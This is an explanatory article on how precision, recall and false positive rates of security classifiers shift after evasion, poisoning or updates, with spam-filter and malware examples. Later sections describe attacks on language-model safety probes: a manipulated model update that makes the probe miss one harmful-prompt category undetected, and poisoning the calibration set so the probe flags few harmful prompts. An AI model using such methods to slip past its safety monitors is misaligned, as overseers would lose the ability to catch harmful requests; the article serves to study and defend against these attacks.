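# Precision, Recall and False Positives in Security Classifiers After Adversarial or Poisoned Updates

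## What do precision, recall and the false positive rate measure?

A security classifier is a program that sorts incoming items into those it should stop and those it should let through. Examples include spam filters, malware detectors, network intrusion detectors and, more recently, filters that block harmful requests to language models. Most security classifiers learn from labelled examples, and their operators retrain them often because spam and malware keep changing. Some of the new training examples come from attackers, who can choose what they send so that an update makes the classifier worse. An update here means any retraining, fine-tuning or recalibration that replaces the model or the threshold in use. To check whether an update has made a classifier worse, operators compare its error rates from before and after. Several such rates are in common use, and they can differ enormously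 for the same classifier.

### A score, a threshold and four counts

Most classifiers compute a score for each item, which is higher the more the item resembles the malicious examples from training, and flag the item if its score is above a threshold. SpamBayes, a statistical spam filter described in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines these scores into one for the whole message. It compares that score with two thresholds to label the message spam, legitimate or "unsure". *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) treats even a three-way filter like this as binary, because in practice the user either sees a message or never does.

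A positive is an item that the system should flag, such as a piece of spam, an infected file or an intrusion, whether or not the system actually flags it. Every other item is a negative. The system can flag or not flag each kind of item, which gives four possible outcomes. The confusion matrix is a table that counts the items in each outcome.

| | The classifier flags it | The classifier lets it through |
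|---|---|---|
| Positive (malicious) | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN), or miss |
| Negative (legitimate) | False positive (FP), or false alarm | True negative (TN) |

A miss harms the defender by letting a malicious item in. A false alarm harms someone who did nothing wrong, such as a sender whose invoice goes to a spam folder or a user whose ordinary question a safety filter refuses. Barreno and colleagues connect these errors to two security goals. Misses violate *integrity*, the goal of keeping attackers away from the system's assets, and false alarms tend to violate *availability*, the goal of keeping attackers from disrupting normal operation. An attacker may want either error. A virus author wants misses, but an unscrupulous merchant might want false alarms that block traffic to a competitor's web store.

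Suppose a classifier receives 1,000,000 items, of which 1,000 are malicious. It catches 95% of the malicious items and wrongly flags 0.1% of the legitimate ones. This gives 950 true positives, 50 false negatives, 999 false positives and 998,001 true negatives. All the standard measures can be calculated from these four counts.

| Measure | Formula | In the million-item example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, or true positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 950 / 1,000 = 95% |
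| False negative rate (FNR) | FN / (TP + FN) | 50 / 1,000 = 5% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 999 / 999,000 = 0.1% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 950 / 1,949 = 48.7% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all items | 998,951 / 1,000,000 = 99.895% |
| F1 | 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) | 0.644 |

Recall is the share of positives that the classifier flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is 1 minus recall. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are positive, so it depends on counts from both classes. It matters most to the analyst who has to open each alarm. Medical writers call recall "sensitivity", 1 minus the FPR "specificity", and precision "positive predictive value".

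The classifier in the example has an FPR of 0.1%, yet more than half of its alarms are false. The FPR is a share of the 999,000 legitimate items, while the proportion of alarms that are false is a share of the 1,949 alarms. The two are easy to mix up, partly because people use "false alarm rate" for both.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A harmonic mean is closer to the lower of its two values than an ordinary average is, so a classifier needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1. F1 does not depend on true negatives.

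Accuracy is close to useless when positives are rare. On the million items, a classifier that flags nothing makes 1,000 errors, all of them misses, and scores 99.9%. This is higher than the working classifier's score of 99.895%, which reflects 1,049 errors.

In real evaluations, accuracy can stay high even when recall drops noticeably. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, tested two Android malware detectors on 10,000 harmless apps from Google's store and 1,000 malicious ones. One detector, which used the feature set of a system named DREBIN, had an accuracy of 0.994 and a recall of 0.964 when the malicious apps came from Chinese app markets. When they came from Google's store instead, its recall fell to 0.846, but its accuracy fell only to 0.980. The detector had partly learned to tell the stores apart, and the address of Google's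 store was among its five strongest signs of a harmless app. Flagging nothing would have given an accuracy of about 0.91 on that mix of apps, so the useful range of accuracy was only from 0.91 to 1.

A common fix is balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, which gives both classes equal weight. The million-item classifier would score 97.5%. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which covers software that looks for early cancer in the oesophagus, warns that balanced accuracy can also overstate a classifier's usefulness, because even a small FPR produces an unmanageable number of false alarms when there are a huge number of negatives.

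### Precision depends on how rare the positives are

Prevalence is the share of positives in the traffic or test set at hand. Write it as p, and let N be the number of items. There are then pN positives, of which the classifier flags recall · pN. There are (1 − p)N negatives, of which it flags FPR · (1 − p)N. Precision is the first of these flagged counts divided by their sum, and N cancels:

precision = p · recall / (p · recall + (1 − p) · FPR)

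With p = 0.001, recall = 0.95 and FPR = 0.001, the formula gives 0.00095 / (0.00095 + 0.000999), which is the 48.7% from the table. Recall and the FPR are each computed within one class, so changing the mix of the two classes does not affect them as long as the kinds of items within each class stay the same. Precision does depend on the mix, and the same classifier would reach a precision of 99.9% on a test set that is half malicious, 90.6% at a prevalence of 1%, and only 8.7% at a prevalence of 0.01%. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) states that, for a fixed FPR above zero, precision approaches zero as positives get rarer, however good the recall.

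Precision depends on the proportion of positives in the data, even when recall and the false positive rate (FPR) stay the same. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) compares a set of 10 positives and 10 negatives with a set of 5 positives and 15 negatives. On both sets, the classifier has a recall of 0.6, an FPR of 0.4 and an accuracy of 0.6. Its precision is 0.6 on the balanced set but 0.33 on the other, where it raises 3 true alarms and 6 false ones.

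A precision figure is therefore hard to use without its prevalence. To study attacks, researchers often build test sets with a much higher proportion of them than real traffic contains, so a product with 99% precision on such a set can still be unusable. An operator who knows the recall and FPR can put the local prevalence into the formula and estimate the precision to expect.

### The base-rate argument

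The classic statement of the problem for security is Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). It begins with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Among a million people, 100 are sick. The test catches 99 of them but also gives a positive result for 9,999 healthy people, so someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being sick. Most people guess far higher because they leave out the base rate, or prevalence, of the disease. This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy.

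Axelsson then imagines a small computer installation with a few tens of workstations and one security officer. The installation produces 1,000,000 audit records a day. He assumes two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 20 records in a million are malicious and p is 0.00002. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If recall drops to a more believable 70% at that FPR, the share of real alarms falls only to 58%. Raising the FPR to 1 in 1,000 reduces the share to about 2%, even with perfect recall.

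So when attacks are rare, the FPR limits a classifier's usefulness, and recall matters much less than one would think. In the million-item example, too, raising recall from 95% to 100% would lift precision only from 48.7% to 50.0%, while halving the FPR would lift it to about 65.5%.

Low precision can matter even when the absolute number of alarms is small, because people may stop checking alarms that are often false. Axelsson groups his records into 100,000 "events" of ten records each, so an FPR of 1 in 1,000 yields 100 false alarms a day. One person could perhaps check them all, but he worries that this person would stop trying. He found no experiments on this in intrusion detection, so he drew on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. This is the least supported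 part of his argument, and he asks for more research on it. It also applies mainly where a human reads the alarms. When a spam filter moves mail on its own, low precision harms the people whose mail it wrongly moves.

He also shows that one can trust the absence of an alarm almost completely, whatever the detector's recall, because nearly all items are harmless to begin with. In the million-item example, 99.995% of the items that the classifier lets through are legitimate, compared with 99.9% for the classifier that flags nothing. An operator who spot-checks a few hundred delivered messages and finds them clean has therefore learned very little about the classifier's recall.

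Axelsson's arithmetic is correct, but he admits that his probabilities are subjective. The choice of what counts as one item (a record, a packet, a login session) also changes both the prevalence and the number of chances for a false alarm. When he compared published detectors with his target, several had FPRs between ten and a thousand times too high. At his base rate, only between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would be real. The best detectors came close to the target, but one of these results came from an evaluation on simulated traffic. Axelsson suspected that the harmless background traffic had hardly varied between training and testing, which would make the measured FPR too low.

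More than twenty years later, Erbacher (2022) judged in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that the fallacy was still in effect. Most of the machine-learning detectors he considered had FPRs of around one in a hundred, with a rare exception at one in a thousand. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and judged that the base-rate fallacy was present in 10% of them and that unsuitable performance measures were at least partly present in more than half. They also surveyed the papers' authors, and 77% of the 49 who answered agreed that the fallacy is frequent in the field.

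### ROC and precision-recall curves

All the figures so far are for one threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the classifier flag more of everything, so recall and the FPR both go up. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the FPR for every possible threshold, from flagging nothing to flagging everything. Random guessing gives a diagonal line between those two endpoints. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Prevalence doesn't affect the curve, because recall is calculated only from positives and the FPR only from negatives. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) compares a set of 100 positives and 100 negatives with a set that has the same positives and 1,900 negatives. The area is 0.934 for both, but at a threshold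 with 68% recall and a 4% FPR, precision is 94.4% on the first set and 47.2% on the second.

The scale of the ROC plot is also a problem for security work. On a plot ten centimetres wide, the million-item classifier's FPR of 0.1% lies a tenth of a millimetre from the left edge, and nearly all of the area under the curve comes from thresholds that nobody would use. Arp and colleagues describe a classifier with 99% recall at a 1% FPR, whose ROC curve looks excellent. With one positive for every hundred negatives, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 true ones. They suggest cutting the curve off at the highest FPR that the application could tolerate. *Partial VOROS* (2025), a paper on cost-aware evaluation, adds precision to the plot instead. A minimum precision α corresponds to a straight line through the origin with slope α(1 − p) / ((1 − α)p), and only classifiers on or above the line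 meet that minimum. In the million-item example, the line for 50% precision has a slope of 999, so at an FPR of 0.1% the classifier would need 99.9% recall, which it just misses at 95%. To reach 90% precision with the same recall, it would have to cut its false alarms from 999 to about 105.

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall over the same thresholds. Its usual summary is average precision, which is roughly the area beneath it. A random ranking has an average precision about equal to the prevalence, so around 0.5 on a balanced set and 0.01 when one item in a hundred is positive. The same classifier had an average precision of 0.918 on one of the two sets from *Model validation in machine learning* and 0.463 on the other. A low value doesn't necessarily mean a poor ranking. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) took a test set of 100 positives and 100 negatives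 and repeated each negative 99 times. Average precision dropped but stayed far above what chance would give. Reports of average precision should therefore include the prevalence.

Researchers disagree about which curve to prefer. Saito and Rehmsmeier find ROC plots deceptive when positives are rare, and Arp and colleagues recommend precision and recall for detecting rare events. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reject the widespread rule that the precision-recall area is better whenever classes are unbalanced. They set the threshold at the score of each positive in turn. The ROC area is then 1 minus the average FPR over these thresholds. The precision-recall area is calculated the same way, except that each FPR is first divided by the share of all items the classifier flags at that threshold, and the average is multiplied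 by the share of negatives before it is subtracted from 1. The classifier flags few items at high thresholds, so the divisor is small and a false positive there lowers the precision-recall area more. Correcting any one mistake in the ranking improves the ROC area by the same amount, whereas the precision-recall area improves most when the mistake is near the top.

On this account, the choice between the two areas should depend on which mistakes matter for the job, not on class balance. An analyst who can open only the fifty highest-scoring alarms each day has reason to focus on the top of the ranking. But McDermott and colleagues also prove that, when prevalence differs enough between subgroups, the precision-recall area gives more weight to improvement in the subgroup where positives are more common. In a simulation with prevalences of 5% and 1%, repeatedly picking the changes that raised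 this area improved the ranking in the 5% group and, in the more realistic version of the test, worsened it in the 1% group. Results on four real datasets were mixed where the subgroups had similar prevalence and clearer where prevalence differed. In security, a subgroup might be one malware family or one topic of request, and an unnoticed decline is especially harmful for rare families. Both areas are only indirect measures for someone judging an update, because the system runs at one threshold, and recall and the FPR at that threshold determine what gets through and what gets blocked.

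### Kinds of attack

Barreno and colleagues classify attacks on learning systems along three axes. One is how the attacker influences the system. A *causative* attack, now commonly called poisoning, changes the training data, and the poisoning rate is the share of the training set that is poisoned. An *exploratory* attack leaves training alone and targets the model already in use. It is called evasion when the attacker alters an item so that the model misses it. Another axis is whether the attacker wants to cause misses or false alarms. They give spam filter examples for all four combinations of influence and error.

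| | Aimed at misses (integrity) | Aimed at false alarms (availability) |
|---|---|---|
| On the training data | Mis-train the filter so that a planned spam campaign gets through | Mis-train the filter so that it blocks legitimate mail |
| On the model in use | Disguise spam so that the existing filter misses it | Flood an inbox with unwanted replies |

The remaining axis is specificity. A *targeted* attack aims at one particular item, such as a rival's bid in a tender, and an *indiscriminate* attack aims at a broad class of items, such as legitimate mail in general. Barreno and colleagues regard this as a spectrum. Combining the three axes gives at least eight classes of attack. Poisoning, unlike evasion, requires the operator to train on the attacker's material, and for a spam campaign this has to happen before the campaign starts. This is easy to achieve where a filter trains on all the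 mail that arrives. It is harder where people carefully label the mail by hand, because the attacker then controls the content of a training example but not its label.

The axes correspond fairly directly to the measures above, since an integrity attack lowers recall and an availability attack raises the FPR. Huang and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, define an availability attack slightly differently, as one that causes so many false positives and false negatives that the system becomes unusable. They also add privacy attacks, which extract confidential information from the model and need not change any error rate. They note that a spammer might cause false positives because a user who keeps losing real mail is likely to turn the filter off and then see every advertisement, which amounts to a recall of zero.

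A targeted attack can succeed completely while barely changing either rate. If an update makes the million-item classifier block 50 legitimate messages from one company that it used to deliver, its FPR rises from 0.100% to 0.105%. Researchers therefore also report the attack success rate, the share of the attacker's chosen targets that the model misclassifies as the attacker intended. They need it most for backdoors, which are errors that an attacker plants through the training data. These errors appear only when an item contains a chosen feature, the trigger, which the attacker adds later. A clean test set has no poisoned or triggered items, so it measures only ordinary performance. Backdoor studies normally report accuracy or recall on the clean test set alongside the attack success rate on items with the trigger.

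## How can an attack or an update move these numbers?

A classifier's error rates can change between two measurements for four reasons: attackers may alter the items they send, an update may change how the classifier scores items, the operator may move the threshold, or the prevalence of positives may rise or fall. Poisoning works through updates, and a backdoor also requires later items that carry its trigger.

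The table shows what each cause does when the other three stay fixed.

| Cause | Recall | FPR | Precision | ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers disguise positives successfully | Falls | Cannot change | Falls | Gets worse |
| An update changes the scores | May go either way | May go either way | May go either way | Stays the same only if the ranking does |
| The operator raises the threshold | Falls or stays level | Falls or stays level | Usually rises | Cannot change |
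| Prevalence rises | Cannot change | Cannot change | Rises | Cannot change |

The precision column assumes that the classifier raises at least some true and some false alarms. One can rearrange the precision formula to give the number of true alarms for each false one:

true alarms per false alarm = p / (1 − p) × recall / FPR

Precision increases with this ratio. Prevalence affects only the first fraction, while the model, the threshold and the attackers' disguises affect only the second.

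### Attackers alter their items

A small spam experiment shows the effect of evasion alone. In *Adversarial Machine Learning: Perspectives from Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2020), Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues tested a naive Bayes filter, which treats each word as separate evidence for or against spam. The set-up, taken from *Adversarial classification* (2018), used 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam, and recorded only which of 54 chosen words each email contained. The filter trained on three quarters of the emails and was tested on the rest, over 100 random splits. The simulated attacker could add one word to a spam message, typically one common in legitimate mail, and knew how the filter would respond.

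| | Accuracy | FNR | FPR as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original mail | 0.886 | 0.19 | 0.680 |
| Mail with altered spam | 0.761 | 0.50 | 0.680 |

The FPR is the same in both rows because the attacker didn't alter legitimate mail, and the filter and its threshold stayed the same. But the printed value, 0.680, must be wrong. Accuracy is 1 − p · FNR − (1 − p) · FPR, where p is 1,813 / 4,601, or 0.394. An FPR of 0.680 would make accuracy on the original mail 1 − 0.075 − 0.412 = 0.513, far below the reported 0.886. If the decimal point is misplaced and the FPR is 0.068, the formula gives 0.884 for the original mail and 0.762 for the altered mail, and both match the table to within rounding. The printed standard deviation of the FPR, 0.100, also looks ten times too large. Variation that large would move accuracy by about 0.06, but accuracy on the original mail varied by only 0.009.

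The table omits precision, but we can calculate it from the corrected FPR. Among 1,000 emails, 394 are spam and 606 are legitimate. Before the attack, the filter catches 319 spam messages and wrongly blocks 41 legitimate ones, so its precision is 319 / 360, or 0.89. Under attack, it catches 197 and still blocks 41, so its precision falls to 197 / 238, or 0.83. The filter now misses half of all spam, but someone who looked only at the blocked mail would see a modest decline. The FNR under attack also varied a lot between splits, with a standard deviation of 0.25, so the average of 0.50 covers both mild and severe failures.

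*Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* (Rios Insua, Naveiro and Gallego, 2020), a follow-up by three of the same researchers, shows how much the damage depends on the classifier. The attacker could change up to two words per spam message, by adding good words or removing bad ones. The paper reports only accuracy, but the attacker again left legitimate mail unchanged, so every lost point of accuracy comes from additional missed spam. Dividing the accuracy loss by 0.394 therefore gives the loss of recall.

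| Filter | Accuracy, original mail | Accuracy, altered spam | Implied loss of recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.891 | 0.774 | 30 points |
| Neural network | 0.905 | 0.764 | 36 points |
| Logistic regression | 0.928 | 0.681 | 63 points |
| Random forest | 0.946 | 0.663 | 72 points |

The random forest was the best filter on ordinary mail but the worst under attack. It could have caught at most 28% of the altered spam, and its accuracy was not far above 0.606, the accuracy of a filter that blocks nothing.

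Evasion leaves the FPR unchanged only while legitimate items stay the same, and outside experiments they change too. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a malware detector was trained on three months of data and then run on later months with a fixed threshold meant to give an FPR of 0.1%. In two of those months the actual FPR was 0.35% and 0.62%, although the detector had not been updated. The area under the ROC curve never fell below 0.9986.

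Over the same period, malware families absent from the detector's training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware. The detector caught between 70% and 96% of the malware from these new families, compared with 97% to 99% from known families. A change in the mix of malware can therefore lower overall recall even if recall within each group stays level. If the detector catches 98% of malware from known families and 80% from new ones, this growth alone lowers overall recall from 97.8% to 94.8%.

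### An update changes the scores

Retraining usually changes the scores a model gives to the same items. The damage depends on whether retraining shifts all the scores together or only some of them.

In an invented example, a classifier's scores follow two bell curves, one with a mean of 0 for legitimate items and one with a mean of 4 for malicious items, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 3.09 gives an FPR of 0.1% and a recall of 82%. If an update adds 1 to every score and the threshold stays the same, the FPR rises to 1.8% and recall rises to 97%. Every item keeps its place in the ranking, so raising the threshold to 4.09 restores both of the old rates. A new threshold can also restore the rates after any other change that preserves the order of the scores, such as doubling them all.

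An update can shift scores like this because its training data contain more spam. In a naive Bayes filter, a higher share of spam in training raises every message's log-odds of being spam by the same amount, provided the word statistics within each class stay the same. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) similarly argues that, for probabilistic classifiers in general, the mix of classes in the training data should not affect the ROC or precision-recall curve on a given test set. The mix can still affect the error rates at a fixed threshold.

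In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured how replacing a language model changes the false positive rate (FPR) of its safety filter. Their filter is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and flags harmful prompts. They set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model with a related one without changing the probe or threshold. Across 18 such comparisons, the FPR at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one.

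The FPR rose most between the base version of the Mistral-7B model and its instruction-tuned version, from 1.01% to 15.12%. Recall also rose, from 0.396 to 0.791. In the one large fall, between two versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the FPR dropped to about a twentieth of its former value and recall dropped from 0.738 to 0.365. In both cases, the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the model ranks inputs, changed by less than 0.006. When recall and the FPR move sharply in the same direction and the ranking hardly changes, most of the movement comes from scores crossing a fixed threshold.

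Shire and Kim examined 156 combinations of update, dataset and model layer, and the FPR changed by a factor of more than 1.5 in 120 of them. A constant shift in the harmless prompts' scores reproduced the new FPR to within a factor of 1.5 in only 32 of those 120. A shift combined with a change in the scores' spread reproduced it in 103. Both calculations used the scores after the update, so they explain the change but don't forecast it.

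### Recalibration can turn false alarms into misses

A change to one subgroup is harder to repair. The invented classifier from earlier has means of 0 and 4 and a threshold of 3.09. Suppose an update raises the scores of 2% of the legitimate items, perhaps installers from one software company, so that their mean becomes 3, and all other scores stay the same. About 46% of the installers now score above the threshold, which adds 0.93 percentage points to the FPR and brings it to about 1.0%. Recall is still 82% because the malicious items' scores haven't changed.

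An operator who promised an FPR of 0.1% now has ten times too many false alarms, and the obvious response is to raise the threshold. Getting back to 0.1% means flagging only about 5% of the installers, because 5% of 2% is 0.1%. This requires a threshold near 4.65, which is higher than the average malicious score, so recall falls to about 26%.

With 1,000 malicious items in a million, the approximate counts are as follows.

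| | Threshold | FPR | Recall | Malicious items missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 3.09 | 0.1% | 82% | 180 | 1,000 | 45% |
| After the update | 3.09 | 1.0% | 82% | 180 | 10,250 | 7% |
| After raising the threshold | 4.65 | 0.1% | 26% | 740 | 1,000 | 21% |

The operator's repair has turned an attack that caused only false alarms into a loss of recall, letting malware through without the attacker having to disguise it. The repair only partly helps the software company. Its installers still have an FPR of 5%, fifty times the target, and account for nearly all of the remaining false alarms. No threshold can restore both the old recall and the old FPR, because the installers now overlap with the malware in the ranking. The area under the ROC curve changes little despite this, falling from 0.998 to 0.993.

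The result depends on how large the subgroup is relative to the permitted FPR. If the update moves only 0.1% of legitimate items in the same way, the FPR rises to 0.15%, and bringing it back to the permitted level lowers recall by just four points. If it moves 5% of them, recall ends up near 15%. Real scores rarely follow neat bell curves, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and don't estimate how often it happens. The operator could also, for example, retrain the classifier, treat the affected subgroup separately, or accept more false alarms for a while.

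Shire and Kim measured a mild version of the same effect without an attacker. After each update, they reset the threshold using harmless prompts they had kept from before, which returned the FPR to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine comparisons where they tried it. For the Mistral-7B update with the largest rise in false alarms, recall after the reset was 0.351, below the original 0.396. On a second dataset, it was 0.626 instead of 0.713. The apparent doubling of recall came entirely from the extra flagging, and the probe was slightly worse at an equal FPR. In the other seven comparisons, recall after the reset stayed close to its old value or exceeded it, so ordinary updates need not cause the severe loss in the invented example.

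Suppose instead that an update lowers the mean score of one malware family, which makes up 5% of all malicious items, to 1. The classifier now misses 98% of that family, but overall recall falls only from 82% to 78%. The FPR stays at exactly 0.1%, so an operator who recalibrates on legitimate items has no reason to change the threshold.

Shire and Kim tried to produce this kind of failure deliberately. They simulated an attacker who controls the update to the language model and wants the probe to miss one category of harmful prompt. For one of the three categories they targeted, the attack succeeded in three of five runs. In those runs, recall on that category fell by at least ten points, both at the old threshold and after the threshold was reset, while checks of the ROC area and the estimated FPR raised no warning. The attack did not meet that standard for the other two categories. It also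 assumes a lot of access, since few attackers can supply the model that a company deploys.

### Where the threshold comes from

An operator can also move the threshold without an update or attack. SpamBayes users can adjust theirs, for example. *Adversarial classification* instead varied the penalty for blocking a legitimate email. It scored a correct decision as 1, a missed spam message as −1, and a blocked legitimate email as −2, −5 or −10. To maximise its expected score, a filter should block a message only if the probability that it is spam is above 60%, 75% or 85% respectively. The paper found that a higher penalty lowered the FPR and raised the FNR in a version of the filter designed to anticipate attacks.

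Security companies often need to reset thresholds at every release, because customers build rules on the scores. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) proposes a method for this at Cisco. It converts each new model's raw scores to a fixed scale on which 0.5 always means an FPR of 0.1% and 0.7 always means 0.01%. The conversion uses only legitimate items, which are plentiful and change more slowly than attacks. In a test on credit-card fraud, a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of legitimate transactions flagged 0.1005% of those held back for testing, and the detector caught 83% of the fraud. The test used a single detector and no attacker, so it doesn't show how well the method works after a manipulated update.

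A scale like this would make the repair from the installer example automatically. A score of 0.5 would still correspond to an FPR of 0.1%, and recall would fall to 26% without any change in the customer's settings. Berlin states that calibration does not measure detection quality, and that a model whose recall has collapsed can still be perfectly calibrated. He therefore wants teams to compare recall at a fixed FPR before they release a new model.

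Setting a threshold for a low FPR also takes a lot of data, because its position depends on only the few highest-scoring legitimate items. Berlin estimates that measuring an FPR of 0.1% to within a quarter of its value requires about 64,000 legitimate items. With 1,000 items, only about one would score above the threshold.

An attacker can poison the items used to calibrate the threshold. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a target FPR of 1%, the threshold sits near the tenth-highest score. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who had placed ten high-scoring harmful prompts in that set. These took the top ten places and pushed the threshold above the score of every harmless prompt. The probe then flagged only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts across the nine comparisons. The attacker needs write access to the stored set or influence over whoever supplies it, but doesn't have to change the classifier.

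### Prevalence changes

A change in prevalence can fully explain a change in precision only if the model, the threshold and the kinds of items within each class have stayed the same. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) gives the example of a particular piece of malware whose network traffic can vary strongly in volume over time.

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) checked the precision formula against measurements of one detector from outside security. The detector's precision was 0.910 in a pool where 82% of items were positive and 0.183 in a pool where 10.5% were. The formula predicted 0.177 for the second pool.

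F1 is calculated partly from precision, so it also changes with prevalence. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), a study of medical imaging, found that F1 did not give robust estimates of performance when prevalence shifted.

Attackers partly control prevalence, since they decide how much spam or malware to send. More attacks raise precision, which can hide the fact that a classifier has gotten worse. Take the million-item classifier from the previous section, with a recall of 95%, an FPR of 0.1% and a prevalence of 0.1%. Suppose an update doubles its FPR in the same week that attacks double. Precision stays at about 49%, even though the classifier now blocks twice as many legitimate items.

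A rise in prevalence can also lower recall if the operator sets the threshold from live, unlabelled traffic. Suppose 1% of prompts are harmful, and a threshold flags 40% of the harmful prompts and 1% of the harmless ones, or about 1.4% of all traffic. An operator without labels might keep flagging the highest-scoring 1.4% after an update. If harmful prompts have grown to 5% of traffic, even a perfect ranking could catch only 28% of them. If they have grown to 25%, it could catch only 5.6%.

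Shire and Kim tested a threshold rule of this kind. When harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% of traffic across the update, recall on their main dataset was between 0.205 and 0.229. When the share reached 25%, recall was between 0.037 and 0.050. The false positive rate also fell, to less than a third of its target in the 5% case, so fewer legitimate users would have complained even though most of the harmful prompts got through.

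## How can poisoned training data make a filter block legitimate material?

An attacker who can send a filter only malicious items can still cause it to block legitimate ones. The attacker fills the malicious items with features that also appear in legitimate items. The operator correctly labels the malicious items and trains the filter on them, so the updated filter counts the shared features as evidence of malice. Researchers demonstrated this attack on a spam filter in 2008 and a related one on a safety classifier for language models in 2026. In both experiments, a poisoning rate of 1% did serious damage, and some checks that seemed sensible failed to detect it.

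### How SpamBayes scores a message

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, which had over 700,000 downloads at the time. The filter splits the header and body of each message into words and similar fragments. For each word, it works out what share of the spam and what share of the legitimate mail in its training set contain that word. The word's score is then

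word score = share of spam with the word / (share of spam with the word + share of legitimate mail with the word)

A word found only in spam scores 1, a word found only in legitimate mail scores 0, and a word equally common in both scores 0.5. If only a few training messages contain a word, the filter moves the word's score towards a preset value, because so few messages are weak evidence.

SpamBayes scores a whole message using at most 150 of the message's words, those with scores furthest from 0.5, and ignores any word that scores between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines the selected words' scores with Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling the results of independent statistical tests. This produces two numbers, H, which is close to 1 when the word scores are mostly high, and S, which is close to 1 when they are mostly low. The message score is (1 + H − S) / 2, which also lies between 0 and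 1. By default, SpamBayes labels a message "ham" (legitimate) if it scores 0.15 or less, "spam" if it scores above 0.9, and "unsure" if it scores in between.

Some email programs file messages labelled "unsure" in a separate folder, and others leave them in the inbox. Nelson and colleagues consider legitimate mail labelled "unsure" nearly as harmful as legitimate mail labelled "spam", because the user either has to search another folder for it or gets little help from the filter. The FPR also depends on whether "unsure" messages count as flagged.

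### Spam full of ordinary words

Nelson and colleagues assumed that an organisation trains SpamBayes on all the mail its users receive and retrains it regularly, for example weekly. The attacker can write anything in the body of a message but has little control over the header, and the filter always trains on the attacker's messages as spam. Careful hand-labelling would not stop this attack, because the messages really are spam and the harm comes from the ordinary words in them.

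The formula for word scores shows why a few messages are enough. In a hypothetical training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, three words are each ten times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. The attacker adds 101 spam messages, about 1% of the enlarged set, each containing all three words. Without the adjustment for rarely seen words, the scores change as follows.

| Legitimate messages with the word | Spam messages with the word, before the attack | Score before | Score after |
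|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

The most common word is still evidence of legitimate mail. The word found in 100 legitimate messages now scores 0.52, so the filter ignores it and no longer counts it in a message's favour. The rarest word has become strong evidence of spam because the attacker wrote 101 of the 112 training messages that contain it, or 90%, despite writing only 1% of all training messages. A word that appeared only in the attacker's messages would score 1.

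A message doesn't need many such words to leave the inbox. Take an invented legitimate message with 20 words that count, all scoring 0.09. If an attack raises some of them to 0.91, Fisher's method gives these results:

- With up to six raised words, the message is still ham.
- With seven to thirteen, it becomes "unsure", because strong evidence on both sides makes H and S both low.
- With fourteen or more, it becomes spam.

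Nelson and colleagues point out that raising one word's score doesn't change other words' scores and never lowers the score of a message containing that word. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail therefore does best by including as many words as possible in the attack emails. They call this a dictionary attack.

The researchers tested the attack on the SpamBayes filter, using a public collection of 92,189 emails built around mail from the energy company Enron. The filter trained on 10,000 messages, half of them spam. Adding 101 attack messages that drew on 90,000 words from internet newsgroups made it misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. A version based on an English dictionary of 98,568 words did less damage because dictionaries leave out the slang and common misspellings that people use in email. An idealised version with every possible word soon made the filter label all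 legitimate mail as spam.

The paper's text does not specify whether the 36% includes messages labelled "unsure", so the figure may not be comparable with another filter's false positive rate. The filter would be close to useless either way, and Nelson and colleagues judge that most users would gain nothing from continuing to use it.

The attack barely affected how the filter classified spam, so an operator who checked only recall would see almost no change. On a mailbox that is half spam, a filter that caught all the spam but also blocked 36% of the legitimate mail would have a precision of 1 / 1.36, or 74%. That precision could make the filter look merely mediocre, even though its user would be losing more than a third of their legitimate mail.

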